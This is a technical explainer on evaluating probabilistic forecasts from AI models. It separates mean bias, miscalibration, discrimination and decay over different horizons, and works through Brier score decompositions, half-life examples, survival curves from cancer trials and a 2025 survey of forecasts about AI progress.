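# Separating bias, miscalibration and differential decay when scoring AI forecasts

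## What are bias, calibration and decay in a forecast?

A probabilistic forecast states how likely an event is, and forecast evaluation compares forecasts with what happened. Meteorologists developed many of the methods in the twentieth century. Researchers now apply them to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which can answer questions about elections, wars or prices with probabilities. The same overall score can result from different faults. The model's probabilities may be too high on average or too close to 0 or 1, or the model may misjudge how fast things change. These faults need different fixes, and an evaluator who doesn't define them separately can easily mistake one for another.

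### One question and its score

Suppose that on 31 March an evaluator asks an AI forecaster, "Will the ceasefire still hold on 30 June?", and the forecaster answers 0.7. Such a question needs a settlement rule and a settlement date (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*). The forecaster may use only information available before it answered. On 30 June the outcome is 1 if the ceasefire holds and 0 if it has collapsed. The forecast error is the forecast minus the outcome, so it is −0.3 if the ceasefire holds and +0.7 if it has collapsed. A positive error means that the forecaster over-predicted the event.

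The Brier score is the squared error, here 0.09 or 0.49, and evaluators average it over many questions. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

The score is named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier complained that existing scoring systems tempted forecasters to seek better scores by announcing something other than what they expected. His formula added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so scores ran from 0 to 2 and were double the modern figure for a yes-or-no question. In his worked example, it rained on three of ten occasions. The actual forecasts scored 0.19, while forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42. The modern formula gives 0.095 and 0.21.

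Squaring the error removes the incentive to hedge, because a forecaster expects its best score when it reports what it believes. Suppose it believes that the ceasefire has a 0.7 chance of holding, and reports p. Its expected score is 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², where lower is better. This is 0.21 if it reports 0.7, 0.25 if it reports 0.9 and 0.30 if it reports 1. For any belief q the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest when p equals q. A scoring rule is proper if no other report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) gives this definition with lower scores as better. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) treats higher scores as better, but the definition is otherwise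 the same.

Many reasonable-looking scores fail the test. If evaluators averaged the distance between forecast and outcome, the same forecaster would expect a score of 0.7 − 0.4p and would do best by forecasting 1. Accuracy also fails, because it counts only whether the forecast fell on the right side of 0.5. Li, Li and Cong (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* that forecasts of 0.55 and 0.95 get the same score.

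A proper scoring rule makes honest probabilities the best strategy for expected score, but a competitor may care more about finishing first. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecaster who treats one side's victory in an even election as certain and answers every related question accordingly. This forecaster does badly half the time but is more likely to finish first than one who reports honest probabilities.

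A Brier score is also hard to interpret without knowing the questions. A forecaster who always states the correct base rate b, the share of such events that happen, has an expected score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for coin-flip events and 0.0475 for events with a 5% chance. Li and colleagues therefore compared each model with a constant forecast at the observed rate, which scored about 0.216 on their more recent questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Four Claude models, since superseded, did better than the constant forecast, scoring between 0.183 and 0.192, while a small Qwen model did worse, scoring 0.234.

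### Mean bias, calibration and discrimination

Mean bias is the average forecast minus the observed frequency over a stated set of questions. If the forecasts on ten questions average 0.6 and four of the events happen, the mean bias is +0.2. Weather services sometimes use "bias" for a ratio. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research gives the example of 120 forecasts of rain in a year with 105 rainy days, which has a "bias score" of 120/105, or 1.14. In this report, bias always means the difference.

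Calibration is a stricter requirement. A forecaster is calibrated if about 30% of the events to which it gives 30% happen, and the same holds for every other probability it uses. It can't be judged from a single forecast. Calibration is also a poor measure of how much a forecaster knows. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model that always gives a probability of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated.

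Paleka and colleagues give a sharper example of how a better-calibrated forecast can be less useful. Suppose one of 100 cardinals will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. The second forecaster is less well calibrated, because one in five of its 10% forecasts comes true and none of its 0.5% forecasts do. But its Brier score is slightly better, at 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 for the first (lower is better).

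The second forecaster has discrimination, the ability to separate events that happen from events that do not. (Older texts often call it resolution, and some give the two words slightly different meanings.) A common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For event forecasts, it is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that did not, with ties counting half. The uniform forecaster gets 0.5, which means no discrimination, and the second gets 0.98. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, adding the same amount to all of them leaves it unchanged, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe. AUROC therefore cannot detect that kind of bias.

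### Overconfidence, and errors without a sign

Overconfident forecasts are too close to 0% or 100%. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) defines a forecast as overconfident when the outcome it favours is less likely than forecast. Forecasts of 90% are overconfident if the events happen 70% of the time, and so are forecasts of 10% if the events happen 30% of the time.

The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts the forecasts into bins of similar probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the observed frequency, drops the sign, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of forecasts:

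ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |average forecast in bin m − observed frequency in bin m|

where n_m is the number of forecasts in bin m and N the total. Dropping the sign has consequences. Take twenty questions in two groups of ten, where seven events happened in the first group and three in the second, and four forecasters who each give one probability to the whole of a group.

| Forecaster | First ten (7 happened) | Last ten (3 happened) | Mean bias | ECE | Brier score |
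|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Too extreme | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Too high | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Too low | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

The "too extreme" forecaster is overconfident throughout but has no mean bias, because its forecasts are too high on the first group and too low on the second, and these errors cancel. The forecasters in the last three rows have different faults but the same ECE and Brier score. All four forecasters have the same AUROC, 0.70. Of the measures so far, only mean bias distinguishes the forecaster who is too high from the one who is too low, but it is zero for both the overconfident forecaster and the calibrated one.

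ECE also has practical problems. A forecaster can bring it close to zero by stating the overall frequency every time. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, and chance alone inflates it. Someone who says 0.5 for each of ten fair coin tosses is perfectly calibrated, but the share of heads will differ from 0.5 by about 0.12 on average. Berta and colleagues tested estimators on realistic data for which they knew the true error, and most of those fitted and evaluated on the same data overestimated it in 69 to 98% of trials. A small difference in ECE between two AI systems on a few hundred questions may therefore be noise.

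### Optimism needs a named outcome

The sign of the mean bias depends on how the questions are worded, so nothing in the table measures optimism or pessimism yet. Suppose a forecaster gives "the ceasefire ends by June" an average probability of 0.6 across ten ceasefires, and four end by then. The mean bias is +0.2. If each question is reworded as "the ceasefire holds through June", the same beliefs give an average forecast of 0.4, six ceasefires hold, and the mean bias is −0.2. The degree of overconfidence stays the same, and so does the Brier score, because (p − y)² has the same value when p and y are replaced by 1 − p and 1 − y.

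A positive mean bias is optimism only if someone has named the event as the favourable outcome. With a ceasefire, most people would name "holds". With a tariff or a government, neither outcome is obviously the favourable one, and an evaluator has to choose one before looking at the results.

Cho and Koshiyama (2026) argue in *OptimismBench* that calibration metrics miss any bias in one direction because they add up unsigned errors. They therefore ask models separately for the probability of success and of failure in 60 short scenarios, such as passing an exam. Their Skew score is P(success) − (100 − P(failure)), in percentage points, and they read a positive value as optimism.

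The formula does not quite support that reading. It simplifies to P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so a positive Skew means that a model's two answers add up to more than 100, whichever outcome the model favours. Answers of 70 for success and 40 for failure give +10, and so do answers of 40 and 70. Cho and Koshiyama also report the average success and failure estimates separately, and these show more directly which outcome a model favours. But the scenarios have no real outcomes, so the test measures consistency between answers and cannot measure mean bias in the sense above.

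### Decay curves and half-lives

The ceasefire question is whether something true today will remain true. Many questions about world events have this form, such as whether a minister will stay in office, a law will stay in force or a record will stand. The answer depends heavily on the horizon, which is the time between making the forecast and the date it refers to. In the ceasefire example, the horizon is three months.

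A decay curve, also called a survival curve, gives the probability S(t) that the condition still holds at time t. It starts at 1 and never rises, provided that "still holds" means "has held without interruption". The probability that the condition has ended by time t is 1 − S(t), so the same curve gives the probabilities for both "holds" and "ends" questions.

The simplest curve assumes a constant rate of ending: in every month, the same fraction of the surviving ceasefires collapses. One number then fixes the whole curve. It is the half-life h, the time after which the condition still holds with probability one half:

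S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

If a certain kind of ceasefire has a half-life of six months, about 11% of those still holding end each month. The chance of lasting three months is 0.71, close to the forecast of 0.7 in the opening example, and it falls to 0.50 at six months, 0.25 at a year and 0.06 at two years. Real conditions may not end at a constant rate. If ceasefires are most fragile in their first weeks, the curve drops steeply and then flattens, and no single half-life describes it. The formula is still a useful standard of comparison. Meteorologists use a cruder one, the "persistence" forecast, which assumes no change and is equivalent to an infinite half-life.

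Differential decay, a descriptive label rather than an established term, means that the outcomes in one test set change at different rates. For example, a government with a half-life of four years has a 0.92 probability of still being in office after six months, while the ceasefire has a 0.50 probability of still holding. A forecaster who applies one intermediate rate to both will set the first probability too low and the second too high, and so can look both pessimistic and optimistic.

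### Three things called decay

Decay, in the sense just given, means that conditions in the world end. Writers on AI forecasting also use the word for a fall in a forecaster's accuracy as the horizon grows, and for a model's knowledge becoming outdated after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data stop. Either of these can be mistaken for decay in the first sense.

Evaluators can measure accuracy at different horizons directly. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduces Prophet Arena, a benchmark that tests models on the same event at several scheduled times before it resolves. But the score at each horizon also reflects the decay curve. A forecaster who knows the six-month half-life exactly and nothing else has an expected Brier score of S(t)(1 − S(t)), which is 0.10 at one month, 0.25 at six months, 0.19 at a year and 0.06 at two years. The forecaster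 seems to get worse and then much better, but only the uncertainty of the outcome changes, not the forecaster's knowledge.

The evidence conflicts on how ageing knowledge affects forecasts. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) reports that Brier scores rise sharply at each model's own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 at September 2024 and 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2 at January 2025. Human forecasters found the earlier and later questions about equally hard, scoring 0.232 and 0.243, so the rise is good evidence that the models had been recalling outcomes from before the cutoff. But it doesn't show much about whether performance declines gradually afterwards. *FOReCAst* (2025) looked for such a decline and found no systematic one as questions moved further from the cutoff.

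Li and colleagues also found no step, and their Claude models scored slightly better on the later questions. The result is weaker because they counted questions as "post-cutoff" from 30 June 2025, which is before the listed cutoffs of three of the four models. Stated cutoffs are also imprecise. Paleka and colleagues got a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 to give the date of a summit in mid-November, though they acknowledge that it may have guessed.

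Knowledge may age faster when its subject changes faster. *LibEvoBench* (2026), a test of programming knowledge, found that models did worse on newer releases of software libraries that keep changing, while their scores on stable libraries stayed flat. This held even for models whose cutoffs came after every release in the test. The paper's explanation is that less code using the newer versions had accumulated by training time.

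Stale knowledge causes forecasting errors when a model starts the decay curve at the wrong date. Suppose a model last had news of the ceasefire twelve months ago, can't access current reports, and must estimate the probability that the truce will hold six months from now. With a six-month half-life, it would answer 0.50 if it counted from today. But it knows only that the ceasefire held a year ago, so it should count eighteen months and answer 0.125. An evaluator who sees the 0.50 might conclude that the model overestimates how long ceasefires last, when it has the right half-life but the wrong start date.

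## How can one forecaster look both optimistic and pessimistic?

Suppose an evaluator lists 200 conditions that hold today and asks an AI forecaster how likely each is to still hold at several later dates. Half of them, group A, are perhaps local truces and have a half-life of three months. The other half, group B, are perhaps coalition governments and have a half-life of twelve months. The evaluator has named persistence as the favourable outcome, so over-predicting it counts as optimism. The forecaster can't tell the groups apart and assumes a half-life of six months for everything, which is twice the true half-life for A and half the true one for B. This is a shared-rate error, which means applying nearly the same rate of change to outcomes whose true rates differ.

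### The sign changes with the horizon

At six months, the forecaster gives every condition a 0.5 chance of still holding. Of the 100 conditions in each group, 25 still hold in A and about 71 in B. The forecasts are therefore optimistic on A, with an average error of +0.25, and pessimistic on B, with an average error of −0.21. An evaluator who pools the groups finds about 96 conditions holding where the forecaster expected 100, and reports a mean bias of +0.021.

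At twelve months, 6 conditions in A and 50 in B still hold, a total of 56, compared with the 50 the forecaster expected. The mean bias is now −0.031. The evaluator's verdict has changed from slightly optimistic to slightly pessimistic, even though the forecaster has used the same half-life throughout.

| Horizon (months) | True share holding, A | True share holding, B | Forecast for both | Error on A | Error on B | Pooled mean bias |
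|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.794 | 0.944 | 0.891 | +0.097 | −0.053 | +0.022 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.841 | 0.707 | +0.207 | −0.134 | +0.037 |
| 6 | 0.250 | 0.707 | 0.500 | +0.250 | −0.207 | +0.021 |
| 8.3 | 0.146 | 0.618 | 0.382 | +0.236 | −0.236 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.063 | 0.500 | 0.250 | +0.188 | −0.250 | −0.031 |
| 24 | 0.004 | 0.250 | 0.063 | +0.059 | −0.188 | −0.064 |

The forecaster is optimistic about A and pessimistic about B at every horizon, but the relative size of the two errors changes. The error on A is largest at six months and then shrinks, because almost everything in A has ended and the forecaster increasingly expects it to have ended. The error on B grows more slowly and is largest at twelve months. The pooled figure therefore mostly reflects A early on and mostly reflects B later.

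Let x = 2^(−t/12) be the true share of B still holding at time t. The forecast is then x² and the true share of A is x⁴. The pooled bias is zero when x² = (x + x⁴)/2. Apart from the starting point x = 1, the only solution between 0 and 1 is x = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618, which puts the crossover date at 8.3 months. An evaluator who asked only about that date would find no mean bias. The forecaster would look perfectly calibrated, because it gave every condition a probability of 0.382 and 38.2% of them still held, even though it was wrong by 0.236 on each group.

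These are expected values, and a real test adds chance variation. Pooling shrinks the measured bias, which makes it much harder to detect. If the outcomes are independent, the evaluator needs about 1,700 questions at the six-month horizon before the pooled bias is twice its standard error (the typical size of the chance variation). A dozen questions from group A would be enough to detect that group's error by the same standard.

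### The sign also changes with the summary

An evaluator might avoid horizons by asking the forecaster how long each condition will last and comparing typical durations, but a typical duration can be defined in more than one way.

The forecaster's median duration is its assumed half-life of six months. The pool's true median is about 5.6 months, the time by which 100 of the 200 conditions have ended, so the forecaster is optimistic by this measure.

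Judged by the mean, the forecaster looks pessimistic instead. When conditions end at a constant rate, the mean duration is the half-life divided by ln 2, or about 1.44 half-lives, because a few conditions last for a very long time. The true means are 4.3 months for A and 17.3 for B, which average 10.8. The forecaster's mean is 8.7 months, more than two months too short. The long-lived members of B raise the true mean but hardly affect the median, because the median is the same whether a government that outlasts the sixth month falls in the seventh or the fortieth.

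### When the verdicts must agree

Let F(t) be the forecast decay curve, averaged over the test set, and G(t) the true share of the test set still holding at time t. If F is at or above G at every time, the true duration is smaller than the forecast duration in the "usual stochastic order", the standard name for this relation (Yu, 2009, *Stochastic Ordering of Exponential Family Distributions and Their Mixtures*). No horizon, median or mean can then make the forecaster look pessimistic about persistence, for three reasons.

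- **Horizons.** The expected mean bias at time t is F(t) − G(t), which is never negative.
- **Median.** At the forecast median, F has fallen to one half. G is no higher, so at least half of the conditions have already ended. The true median therefore can't be later than the forecast median.
- **Mean.** The mean duration equals the area under the decay curve. A condition that lasts nine months counts as 1 for nine months and 0 afterwards, so it adds nine months to the area. A curve that is never lower can't have a smaller area.

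If F is on or below G throughout, the same arguments apply in reverse. Some of the differences may be zero, but no two can have opposite signs.

If the curves cross, F is above G at some horizons and below it at others, so the mean bias changes sign. The effect on the median and the mean depends on where the curves cross. Whether the forecast median is too long or too short depends only on which curve is higher at the true median. In the example, the true median is 5.6 months, and the forecast there is 0.525 instead of 0.5, so the forecast median is too long. The mean depends on the whole area under the curve. The forecast curve encloses 0.2 months more than the true one before they cross at 8.3 months and 2.4 months less afterward, so the forecast mean is too short.

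The sign of the measured bias can also depend on when the evaluation stops. Medical statisticians use a "restricted mean", the area under the curve up to a chosen cutoff. With a cutoff at twelve months, the forecaster expects conditions to last 6.5 months on average, and the true average is 6.4. With a cutoff at eighteen months, it expects 7.6, and the true average is 7.7. The sign changes at a cutoff of about 15 months.

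Crossing curves are common enough in cancer trials to cause practical problems. In *Pitfall in the Design and Analysis of Comparative Oncology Trials*, McCaw, Kim and Wei (2022) reconstructed data from a trial of the drug pembrolizumab against placebo, each added to chemotherapy, for small-cell lung cancer. The outcome was progression-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer getting worse. The two curves intertwined for the first four months. The median was 4.3 months with the drug and 4.5 with the placebo, a difference that chance could easily produce. But the restricted mean over eighteen months was 6.2 months with the drug and 5.0 with the placebo, which is hard to attribute to chance.

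A trial of nivolumab against the chemotherapy drug docetaxel produced a clearer reversal. According to *The Utilization of the Immune System in Lung Cancer Treatment*, median progression-free survival was 2.3 months with nivolumab and 4.2 months with docetaxel, but after one year 19% of nivolumab patients were still progression-free, compared with 8% on docetaxel. The confidence intervals don't overlap on either measure. A forecast for the nivolumab patients based on the docetaxel curve would have been optimistic about the median and pessimistic about the one-year figure.

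### Why mixing fast and slow outcomes makes the curves cross

Within each group of the example, conditions end at a constant rate, but the rate for the whole pool falls over time. The pool starts with equal numbers of A and B, so it first shrinks at the average of their two rates, which corresponds to a half-life of 4.8 months. (Rates are proportional to 1/half-life, and the average of 1/3 and 1/12 is 1/4.8.) Conditions in A end faster, so B's share of the pool grows. After six months, B makes up 74% of what is left, and the pool is shrinking as if its half-life were 6.7 months. After a year, B makes up 89%, and the equivalent half-life is nine months and still rising towards twelve.

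The forecaster's six months lies inside that range. For the first four months, the pool shrinks faster than the forecaster assumes, so the true curve drops below the forecast. After that, the pool shrinks more slowly than assumed, and the true curve crosses the forecast at 8.3 months and stays above it.

Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, describe this selection effect in populations of people, animals and machines. In one example, 80% of a population leaves at a constant rate of 0.06 per period and the rest at 0.01. The rate for the whole population starts at 0.05 and declines towards 0.01, although no individual's risk has changed. They apply the idea to released prisoners, whose rate of reoffending falls with time since release. Individual prisoners may be reforming, or the group may include some who were always likely to reoffend, and did so early, and others who never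 were. The pooled curve alone can't show which explanation is right. The same problem arises with truces that seem to become safer with age. An evaluator needs information about the individual truces to tell whether a forecaster has misjudged how risk changes over time or has failed to distinguish fragile truces from solid ones.

A shared half-life produces a crossing exactly when it is between 4.8 and twelve months. A result of Yu's implies that a constant-rate curve stays on or below a mixture of such curves at all times if and only if its rate is at least the mixture's average rate, which here means a half-life of 4.8 months or less. For two equal groups, the "if" part holds because the arithmetic mean of 2^(−t/3) and 2^(−t/12) is never less than their geometric mean, which is 2^(−t/4.8). A forecast that assumes a half-life of twelve months or more is never below the curve for B, and so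 never below the pool.

It leads to only one, and always in the same direction. On a logarithmic scale a constant-rate curve is a straight line, while a mixture of such curves bends upwards, so after their common starting point the two can meet at most once. A forecaster with an intermediate shared rate therefore over-predicts persistence at short horizons and under-predicts it at long ones. The median and the mean can fall on either side:

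| Half-life assumed for both groups | Short horizons | Median duration | Mean duration | Long horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 4.8 months | Too low | Too short | Too short | Too low |
| 4.8 to 5.6 months | Too high | Too short | Too short | Too low |
| 5.6 to 7.5 months | Too high | Too long | Too short | Too low |
| 7.5 to 12 months | Too high | Too long | Too long | Too low |
| Over 12 months | Too high | Too long | Too long | Too high |

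Tuning the shared half-life corrects one error but worsens another. Setting it to 7.5 months makes the forecast mean exactly right, but the forecaster then over-predicts persistence at six months by 0.096, more than four times as much as before. Only a curve with the shape of the mixture would be right at every horizon, and even that would leave the errors on A and B.

### A real case: human forecasts of AI progress in 2025

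In one survey about AI, the forecasts were too high on some questions and too low on others. AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, ran the survey with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. It asked what would happen by the end of 2025, and 421 people responded, though every question was optional. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, analysed the results. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains that the forecast for each question is the median of the respondents' median predictions.

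| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Latest value at the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast minus outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | −$14.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | +1.4 points |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 points |
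| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 points |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 points |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 points |
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |

"Too high" and "too low" are safer terms here than "optimistic" and "pessimistic". Three-quarters of the respondents gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to extremely bad outcomes, so they might not have seen fast progress as good. Unlike in the worked example, all the questions had the same end date, so the survey can show that the sign of the error changes from one quantity to another, but not whether it would also have changed with the horizon.

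The forecasts for revenue and public concern together look like a shared-rate error. The respondents' medians imply that revenue would grow 3.4-fold from the figure they were given, and that concern would grow more than fourfold. Revenue grew almost fivefold over the year, and concern grew by less than two-thirds. The respondents forecast similar multiples for two quantities that grew at very different rates, so they were too low on revenue and too high on concern. Two questions are weak evidence of a general habit, though, and Epoch AI suspects that many people picked a round number for public concern, such as 1% or 2%, without thinking hard about it.

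### Splitting the revenue miss

The revenue forecast can be wrong because the respondents started from the wrong value or because they applied the wrong growth rate to it. The $4.7 billion in the survey was out of date because the largest part of it was an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. With hindsight, Epoch AI estimates that the true value at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion.

The outcome was 1.9 times the forecast. If the respondents started from the $4.7 billion, that ratio is the product of two factors:

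30.4/16 = (6.4/4.7) × (4.75/3.40), or 1.90 = 1.36 × 1.40

The first factor is the error in the starting value. The second is the error in growth. The respondents expected revenue to grow 3.40-fold, but it grew 4.75-fold from $6.4 billion. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, 0.64 = 0.31 + 0.33, so the stale starting value accounts for about 48% of the miss and the error in growth for the other 52%.

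The share of the shortfall attributed to the starting value depends on the order of the corrections when measured in dollars, but not on the logarithmic scale. In dollars, correcting the starting value first raises the forecast from $16 billion to $21.8 billion, which closes 40% of the shortfall. Correcting growth first makes the starting value's share 56%.

The split assumes that respondents multiplied the figure they were given, and there is some evidence that they did. In their written explanations, many respondents extrapolated growth of "2-3×" a year, which would turn $4.7 billion into $9 to $14 billion. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, predicted about $17 billion and later concluded that this must have come from multiplying the survey's baseline. Cotra's forecasts were too high on most of the benchmarks and on public concern, so one person's answers,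 like the medians, contained errors in both directions.

But a careful respondent could have avoided the stale figure. The survey text, reproduced in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), dated OpenAI's $3.6 billion to August and gave $1.6 billion for December 2023. Continuing that growth for four more months gives $5.4 billion, very close to the $5.5 billion OpenAI actually reached. Respondents who did this and still answered $16 billion had nearly the right starting value, so almost all of their error was in the growth rate. Others may have forecast the year's total revenue by mistake. The question asked for annualised revenue, a month's revenue multiplied by twelve, which is higher than the year's total when revenue is rising fast. Cotra recalls making that mistake, but Epoch AI doubts that it explains much, because nine of the 33 written explanations mentioned annualised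 revenue and only two were clearly about the full year.

The respondents' growth forecast was in line with the recent trend, but they missed an acceleration. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number* that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.1-fold in 2024, so a forecast of 3.4-fold growth was slightly above the previous year's pace. Growth in 2025 was 4.7-fold.

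Part of that acceleration may come from combining companies that grow at different rates. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's revenue was growing 3.4-fold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If each company had kept to its own rate from the end of 2024, their combined revenue would have grown 4.3-fold in the first year and 5.5-fold in the second, because the faster-growing company would have made up more and more of the total. The decay example shows the opposite effect, where the pool's decay slows as the slowest-decaying conditions come to dominate it, so applying one rate to the whole pool produces a predictable direction of error in both cases.

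Respondents had some of the information they needed to see this. The survey text included the rise in Anthropic's revenue from $100 million in September 2023 to a projected $1 billion at the end of 2024. Using the survey's figures to extend each company's growth separately gives about $18 billion for OpenAI and $6 billion for Anthropic by the end of 2025. The total of $24.5 billion is still too low but much closer to the outcome than $16 billion. This calculation has the benefit of hindsight. OpenAI's reported revenue had barely risen between June and August 2024, and a forecaster who gave more weight to those two months would have expected less.

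An outdated starting value also affected the Cybench forecast. Binksmith and colleagues told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. The median respondent forecast 62%, a gain of 27 points. The same gain from 45% would have given 72%, halfway between that forecast and the outcome of 82%.

The pooled forecast for FrontierMath looked accurate because two errors cancelled. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best reported score from 2% to about 24%. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was around 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and around 10% above it afterward. The median of all the answers was 40%, and the outcome was 40.7%.

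## Which part of a score is bias and which is miscalibration?

At six months, the forecaster with one shared half-life gives every condition a 0.5 chance of still holding. Its Brier score is therefore 0.25, the same as for someone who knew nothing and answered 0.5 every time. This score alone doesn't show whether the forecaster is biased, overconfident or short of information, so evaluators split it into parts. The meteorologist Allan Murphy published the best-known split in 1973.

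### Murphy's split

Take all the questions that received the same probability p, and let o be the share of those events that happened. A share o of the squared errors equal (1 − p)² and the rest equal p², so their average is

o(1 − p)² + (1 − o)p² = (p − o)² + o(1 − o)

The term (p − o)² is the squared gap between the forecast p and the frequency o. The term o(1 − o) is the error that would remain if the forecaster had forecast o. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, traces this two-part version to a 1963 paper by Sanders.

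Murphy's version also breaks up the remainder. Let ō be the frequency of the event over the whole test. The average of o(1 − o) equals ō(1 − ō) minus the variance of o, because the average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance. Averaging over all the questions then gives

Brier score = average of (p − o)² − average of (o − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

Meteorologists call these terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. The first name is confusing, because a high "reliability" value means poor calibration. Newer papers call them miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty.

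The twenty questions used earlier to compare four forecasters illustrate this split. Seven of the first ten events happened and three of the last ten did, so uncertainty is 0.25. All four forecasters gave the two groups of ten different probabilities, so discrimination is 0.04 for each. The calibrated forecaster has no miscalibration and scores 0 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.21. The "too extreme", "too high" and "too low" forecasters are 0.2 away from the true frequency on every question, so each has a miscalibration of 0.04 and scores 0.25.

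Discrimination in this sense doesn't depend on direction. A forecaster who gave 0.3 to the first ten questions and 0.7 to the last ten would also get 0.04, because its forecasts still separate the likely questions from the unlikely ones. Its miscalibration would be 0.16. The reversal does lower AUROC, from 0.70 to 0.30.

A constant forecast at the base rate scores exactly the uncertainty term, so a forecaster beats it only if its discrimination exceeds its miscalibration. This helps in reading a result from Li and colleagues, who split the scores of Claude Opus on Polymarket questions:

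| Questions | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved by the end of 2024 | 0.023 | 0.048 | 0.233 | 0.207 |
| Resolved from 30 June 2025 | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.215 | 0.193 |

The Brier score was better on the later questions, mostly because their outcomes were less evenly balanced and so easier to predict. The model's advantage over the base rate (discrimination minus miscalibration) fell slightly, from 0.025 to 0.022, because its discrimination worsened by more than its calibration improved. The confidence intervals for the two periods overlap for both discrimination and miscalibration, so chance may explain part of either change.

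### The same split for any proper score

Murphy's algebra relies on squared errors, but the same idea applies to other scoring rules. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) define the parts of a score as differences between the average scores of three sets of forecasts: the originals, a recalibrated set, and a constant forecast at the base rate. Recalibrating means replacing each probability with how often the event happened among the questions given that probability.

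- **Miscalibration** = original score − recalibrated score
- **Discrimination** = base-rate score − recalibrated score
- **Uncertainty** = base-rate score

Under any scoring rule, the original score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. If the rule is proper, neither miscalibration nor discrimination can be negative in expectation. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) derived such a split for proper scores in general, after DeGroot and Fienberg had done so for yes-or-no events.

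The size of each part depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so confident misses incur a large penalty. On the twenty questions, miscalibration under this rule is 0.154 for the "too extreme" forecaster and 0.118 each for the "too high" and "too low" forecasters. Discrimination is 0.082 for all three. They score the same as the base rate under the Brier score but worse than it under the logarithmic score.

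Foster and Hart (2026) show in *Proper Calibeating* that if a forecaster's miscalibration shrinks to zero under the Brier score, it also shrinks to zero under every bounded proper score. This result does not cover the logarithmic score, which is unbounded. Comparisons of discrimination can depend on the scoring rule. Foster and Hart construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters whose ranking under the Brier score does not hold under another proper score.

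### Estimating the recalibrated forecasts

Murphy's formula is exact when a forecaster uses a few distinct probabilities many times each. But an AI system may answer 0.62, 0.63 and 0.655 only once each. The evaluator then has to estimate how often events happen at each forecast level, and the formula's split of the score depends on the estimation method.

The traditional method uses bins, as the ECE does, and wide bins hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.6 to half the questions and 0.8 to the rest, but 80% of the events in the first half happen and 60% of those in the second. Every forecast is off by 0.2. In a bin that covers both values, the average forecast and the frequency of events are both 0.7, so the forecaster appears perfectly calibrated.

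| Method | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Sum, with uncertainty of 0.21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each forecast value separately | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Murphy's formula with one bin | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.03 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Linear recalibration | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.24 |

The actual Brier score is 0.24, so the binned parts don't add up to the total. The missing 0.03 comes from differences between forecasts inside the bin.

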